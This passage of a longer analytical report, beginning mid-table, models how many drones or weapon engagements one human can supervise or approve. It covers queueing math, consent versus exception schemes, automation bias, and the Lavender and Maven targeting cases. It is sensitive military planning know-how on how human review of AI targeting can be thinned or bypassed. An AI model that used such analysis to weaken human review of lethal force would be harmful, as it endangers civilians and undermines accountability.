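| 19 | 16.0 min | 18 | 18 | 53 s |
| 43 | 24.6 min | 18 | 19 | 78 s |
| 46 | 6.3 min | 10.6 | 15 | 25 s |

The cap of 18 explains some of the high values in the last column, but not why managers allowed only ten aircraft in Sector 3. Hanson and colleagues did not know the reason, but they noticed that crossing times there varied greatly and suggest that this made the traffic more complex. Crossings in Sector 46 were short but uniform, and its managers had raised the limit. The calculation was also unstable. Choosing a different week in the same autumn changed a sector's result by 1.9 aircraft on average, and by as much as 4.6.

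In November 2018, the FAA replaced the crossing-time table with a workload model developed with the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) acknowledges that the old method ignored differences in workload and complexity between sectors and did not cover sectors that controllers often combine. FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, the rule in force in mid-2026, still uses a workload model to set the basic limits. Managers can adjust these limits for storms, turbulence or failed navigation aids, and must record their analysis of every red alert. The rule does not give the model's task times or the share of time the model allows controllers to be busy.

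A report from the US National Academies describes a MITRE model that uses flight data to simulate the traffic in each sector. Flights in complex traffic take more of the controller's time, so a sector reaches capacity with fewer flights. In the Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain*, a committee judged the FAA's model of controllers' task times better than earlier ones because it accounts for traffic complexity.

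### Controllers and drone operators

Pilots do most of the work of operating the aircraft in a sector, so a limit of 15 aircraft per sector doesn't justify giving one operator 15 drones. An airliner normally has two pilots, who together spend 18 minutes on a nine-minute sector crossing. The controller spends 36 seconds, or about 3% of the human attention the flight receives. If the controller is busy, the pilots keep flying the aircraft and deal with any faults. With a drone, the software or the operator has to do the pilots' work.

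More than one controller may also be handling the 15 aircraft. Welch defines a sector's capacity as what its controller team can safely handle, so dividing aircraft by sectors does not give the number of aircraft per controller.

Welch's calculation for a long, tube-shaped sector between two airports is a closer match for drones cruising on separate routes. Conflicts and handovers are negligible in such a sector, so each aircraft needs only 17 seconds of recurring work every ten minutes. The fan-out equation gives 583/17 + 1, or about 35 aircraft, and limiting the controller's busy time to 80% reduces this to 28. An operator might supervise a similar number of drones in transit if software replaced the pilots and each drone needed no more attention than a cruising airliner.

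That comparison fails when the drones come under attack. Air traffic managers look for overloads at least an hour ahead and can keep aircraft on the ground until there is room for them. These controls matter because simultaneous problems cause long waits in a full sector, as in any fleet at its fan-out limit. If all 15 aircraft needed their 36 seconds at once, the last would wait 504 seconds. A drone unit can control entry by choosing how many aircraft to launch, but after that the enemy decides when they need help and how many need it at once.

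Controllers can also get help by splitting a sector. In the 2007 model, capacity grows roughly with the square root of volume, so each half of a divided sector can handle about 71% as many aircraft as the whole. Together the halves handle 41% more than the whole, with twice the staff. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives an example in which a sector that accepts 40 aircraft an hour is split into two that accept 30 each. A drone operator can divide a fleet in the same way only if a second operator and control station are ready. Even then, the second operator has to work out what each drone is doing while the attack continues.

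The drone operator's task is easier in some ways. A controller has to keep every aircraft safe and usually instructs each crew separately, whereas a drone operator may be able to send one order to a whole group, leave collision avoidance to software and accept some losses. Sector limits are therefore not an upper bound on how many drones one operator can supervise, and the swarms of a hundred or more vehicles in the OFFSET trials are consistent with them.

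When drones are under attack, the number one operator can supervise depends on the worst minute, because nobody can delay the demands on the operator's attention. If each threatened drone will be lost within 60 seconds unless the operator acts, and saving one takes 30 seconds of attention, the operator can save two, whether the fleet has four drones or 28.

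## How many engagements one person can approve

A group of loitering munitions may need no help with flying or navigation and still keep its operator fully occupied, if a person has to approve every attack. The limit then depends on the number of decisions, not the number of vehicles. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target. If the operator can be busy for only a certain share of each hour, the ceiling is

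approvals per hour = 3,600 × permitted utilization / seconds per decision

Planners often cap an operator's busy time at 70%. At one minute per decision, one person can then approve 42 engagements an hour. Rejections take the same time, so an operator who rejects one proposal in three approves only 28.

The decision rate also determines how many munitions one person can supervise. If each munition circles for 30 minutes and needs one decision, a person who makes 42 decisions an hour can supervise an average of 21 munitions in the air. If each munition circled for an hour, that average would rise to 42, but the number of attacks per hour would not increase. Longer flights likewise do not raise the delivery rate of Ukraine's cargo drones.

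### When targets cannot wait

The hourly ceiling assumes that a target will still be there when the operator gets to it. But a missile launcher may drive away, and an incoming missile can be intercepted only before it hits. Suppose targets appear at random, decision times vary as in the simple open queue, and the operator takes targets in order of arrival. The share of targets decided on too late is then e^(−(1 − u)D/d), where u is the operator's utilization, D is how long each target can be engaged after it appears, and d is the average time per decision.

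| Time per decision | Decisions per hour at 70% utilization | Decided too late if each chance lasts 60 s |
|---|---|---|
| 120 s | 21 | 86% |
| 60 s | 42 | 74% |
| 30 s | 84 | 55% |
| 20 s | 126 | 41% |
| 15 s | 168 | 30% |

An operator who needs 15 seconds per target could accept only about 60 targets an hour and still decide on 95% of them in time. The operator would then be busy 25% of the time. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a real operator would skip targets that had already gone.

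Targets that appear together are harder still. If 20 appear at once, each decision takes 15 seconds and each chance lasts 60 seconds, the operator can decide four in time. Deciding all 20 in time would require five operators with four targets each, or one operator who needed only three seconds per target. If one such group appeared every hour, reviewing all of it would take five minutes, or 8% of the operator's time, so average workload would not reveal the problem.

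The weapons do not fire at the other 16 targets under management by consent, but under management by exception they fire at all 16 without review. Suppose 19 of the 20 targets are enemy missiles and one is a friendly aircraft, and the operator picks four at random and judges them correctly.

| Scheme | Missiles left unengaged, on average | Chance of firing at the friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
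| Consent | 15.2 | 0% |
| Exception | 0 | 80% |

The same shortage of time means that some targets are not fired at under consent, and some are fired at without human review under exception. Software could reduce the danger under exception by showing the operator the targets with the least certain identifications first. If the friendly aircraft were among the first four shown 90% of the time, the chance of firing at it would fall from 80% to 10%. This would not help with an aircraft that the software had misidentified with high confidence.

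*Warfare* (2026), an entry on autonomous weapons, calls a weapon *on the loop* if a human supervises it and *out of the loop* if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It treats the difference as generally one of degree. In the salvo, a weapon under management by exception is on the loop for four targets and effectively out of the loop for 16.

### Whether a review catches mistakes

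The formula counts correct and mistaken decisions alike. Suppose 5% of the computer's proposals are wrong, and an operator catches 80% of the errors in a one-minute review but only 40% in a 15-second one. At 70% utilization, an operator who takes a minute per review approves about 0.4 mistaken attacks an hour. One who takes 15 seconds reviews four times as many proposals and approves about 5 mistaken attacks an hour, twelve times as many.

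Experiments give some support to consent as the safer scheme, though it protects against mistakes only if the operator has time to look for them. In the study by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, people performed best and trusted the system most under consent. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* summarizes that study, but also cites work in which management by exception improved performance in scheduling and carrying out tasks, and in which performance under consent fell sharply as workload rose.

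People may approve bad proposals even when they have time to review them. According to *Automation Architecture*, laboratory work published by Cummings in 2004 showed that people were still likely to approve a computer's recommendations when the system was unreliable. The operators of simulated combat aircraft whom Dunlap and colleagues studied had also got used to accepting proposals that were usually right.

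More accurate software can make this habit worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 99% of proposals are right, an operator who reviews 42 an hour sees a wrong one only about every 2.4 hours, and so has little reason to keep checking.

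Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In rounds where participants could check the advice against the picture, members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials.

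Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They were more likely to change them when told that the adviser, whether an AI system or a person, had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people judge when to trust such systems. But the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public, and people who are close to guessing have more reason to take advice. The experiment involved no real danger and no long shift of repetitive approvals.

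Patriot crews in 2003 had 15 seconds to veto an engagement. If each decision took 15 seconds, a crew could review one target, and a second one announced at the same moment would go unreviewed. More time might not have saved the two allied aircraft the crews shot down, given their faulty displays and poor training. Extra seconds help only if the operator can check the system's proposal against better information. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even in people as highly trained as pilots.

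Requiring a human decision does not guarantee a more accurate one, because people can also reject correct information. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, decided otherwise.

### The disputed 20 seconds

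The best-known figure for the time a person spends on a target is 20 seconds, from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. An intelligence officer told The Guardian of spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval" (quoted in UPI, 2024). A source in the +972 article describes the 20 seconds as a check that the target was male (excerpted in Longreads, 2024).

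At 20 seconds per decision and 70% utilization, one person could approve 126 targets an hour. But the officer spoke of dozens a day, and even 60 would take 20 minutes. On these figures, the officer had time for longer reviews, unless other duties filled the day. Another officer described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, which might explain the short reviews better than a lack of time.

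The Guardian reported that Lavender had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. Spending 20 seconds on each would take one person 206 hours. Ten minutes on each would take 6,167 hours, or about eight weeks for 20 people working 40 hours a week. A longer check would therefore have been possible with more staff or more time.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not as a list of people eligible for attack. Its rules require an analyst to identify each target independently, an intelligence officer to approve it and an operational commander to decide on the strike. They also require a separate assessment of expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike. The two accounts do not necessarily contradict each other on every point, because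 the IDF describes its rules and the officers described what they did.

If the process has several stages, the 20 seconds may cover only one of them. Suppose an analyst spends 20 seconds on a target, an approving officer spends one minute and a commander spends three. With one person at each stage, the process can handle only 14 targets an hour at 70% utilization, because the commander takes longest. Making the analyst faster would not raise that number.

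Kahn and colleagues think the original reports of decisions made within seconds are probably wrong, and they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders accepted. In an NZ Herald report based on more than a dozen interviews, people familiar with the military's practices said it had greatly increased the number of civilian casualties it would accept. Some argued that automation had enabled this by making it easy to generate large numbers of targets. If commanders set loose thresholds for confidence or civilian casualties, a longer review could still approve each strike because it followed the rules.

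### From 20 people to 13,000 targets

US figures mostly describe whole organizations. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, software that combines sensor data, highlights possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. In exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

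The comparison is between exercises and a war, and it counts the people needed for the whole process, not the time spent on each approval. Kahn and colleagues restate it as a hundredfold reduction in the time needed to target accurately, but Probasco gives staff numbers. Much of the saving came from work done before the decision, such as collecting data and matching weapons to targets.

Army leaders also hoped that the system would let firing units make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour. This goal includes decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work and were busy 70% of the time, they would have 50 seconds per decision. If two of them had to agree on each target, each person would have 25 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve every decision would have 2.5 seconds for each.

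The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which it calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026). After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor (2026) cites.

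The system may be able to handle many more. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. The table shows how much time each approver would have per target with either one or 20 approvers on duty around the clock, each busy 70% of the time.

| Rate | Targets per hour | Time per target, 1 approver | Time per target, 20 approvers |
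|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 in 38 days (Iran) | 14 | 3 min | 59 min |
| 1,000 in 24 hours (Iran) | 42 | 1 min | 20 min |
| 5,000 in 24 hours (reported capacity) | 208 | 12 s | 4 min |
| 1,000 in an hour (Army goal) | 1,000 | 2.5 s | 50 s |

The first day's strikes came at almost exactly one a minute, which would have given a single approver a minute for each. Twenty approvers sharing the work would have had about 20 minutes per strike, enough for a fairly careful review. Judging whether the approvals were hasty therefore requires knowing how many people shared them, as well as the totals. The totals also obscure bursts, and they combine targets that planners could have examined before the war with moving targets that required quick decisions.

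Accounts conflict on the quality of review. CSIS concludes that the software can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement. Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify its results is eroding. Neither account gives the share of wrong proposals that reviewers caught, which would be the most direct evidence.

One strike in the first 24 hours hit a school. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary US military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials attributed the error to people, not to new technology. A reviewer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have found nothing wrong, even with 20 minutes instead of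 20 seconds. The reviewer would have needed a second source, such as a recent photograph, to catch the mistake.

Faster software can also give an approver more time. If a launcher will stay in place for 30 minutes and the staff need 25 minutes to locate it and choose a weapon, the commander has five minutes to decide. If software reduces the staff's work to one minute, the commander has 29. Commanders can use the time saved for longer reviews or for more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

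### What a person should have to approve

Some military leaders say that a person should decide on every engagement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, promised that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Deciding on each engagement separately lets the approver consider what is near the target at that moment. It also identifies someone who is responsible for the result, although Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids are vulnerable to ethical problems over accountability.

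The drawback of individual approval is that it limits the rate of strikes, and how much that matters depends on what extra strikes achieve. Feldstein argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If so, limiting an attacking force to 42 approvals an hour per person may harm it less than one would expect from the number of strikes it forgoes. An attacker can also usually add approvers or wait. But individual approval has little value if approvers accept everything. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

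A commander can instead approve a group of targets, an area or a set of conditions in advance. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson describes an argument she heard for treating a section of sea as hostile once civilian ships have had time to leave. Weapons could then attack vessels there even if their software could not identify each one exactly. The force would have to keep its own vessels out of danger. Manson's sources expected more tolerance for such risks at sea than in a city, where civilians cannot simply leave.

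Approving an area removes the hourly limit. A commander who spent ten minutes on one decision covering 20 targets would spend 30 seconds per target, but would judge the area rather than each ship. That judgement becomes less reliable with time. If a civilian ship enters the area once every two hours on average, the chance that one has entered is 22% after half an hour and 63% after two hours. To keep the chance below 5%, the approval would have to expire after six minutes, unless something else could detect civilian ships and stop the attack.

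*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) makes a broader case for moving away from direct control. It defines "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. It is difficult to provide enough of this control without limiting what the system can do autonomously, and the paper proposes "meaningful human command" as a way to ease this conflict. For group approval, the practical question is which limits on place, time and type of target the commander must set before the weapons act.

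Defence against a salvo is the strongest reason to let machines act alone. The attacker chooses when to fire and how many missiles to send, so the defender cannot spread out the decisions. In the example with 20 targets, waiting for consent leaves about 15 missiles unengaged. Automatic fire may be acceptable where almost everything that matches a missile's speed and path is a missile. The Patriot shootdowns show that it is dangerous where friendly aircraft share the airspace. A commander could limit automatic fire to the duration of an attack, or require consent for anything that flies like an aircraft. If three of the 20 targets did, an operator could review them in 45 seconds while the system engaged the rest.

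### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson considers this wording vague and thinks it implies supervision, not a human decision on each attack. The phrase sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions per hour, so it could fit individual approval, approval of an area or a veto, depending on what counts as appropriate.

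That ambiguity had practical consequences in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, disagreed over the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. According to Bateman and Manson, the negotiations depended partly on the word "appropriate".

International texts address automation bias more directly. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that the provisional text of May 2025 from United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, included a directive to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Neither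 provision specifies how long a person should take over each approval or how many they can approve in a given period.

A numerical rule would be easy to write but hard to make effective. A minimum of one minute per decision would limit each approver to 42 an hour at 70% utilization, but an approver could let the minute pass without checking anything. The rule would also have to state what happens to targets that nobody has reviewed by the deadline. In the 20-target salvo, the operator could decide only one target in 60 seconds, so the weapons would leave the other 19 unengaged under consent but attack them without review under exception. A force could instead test its reviewers by inserting known errors into exercises and measuring how many they catch at different decision rates.
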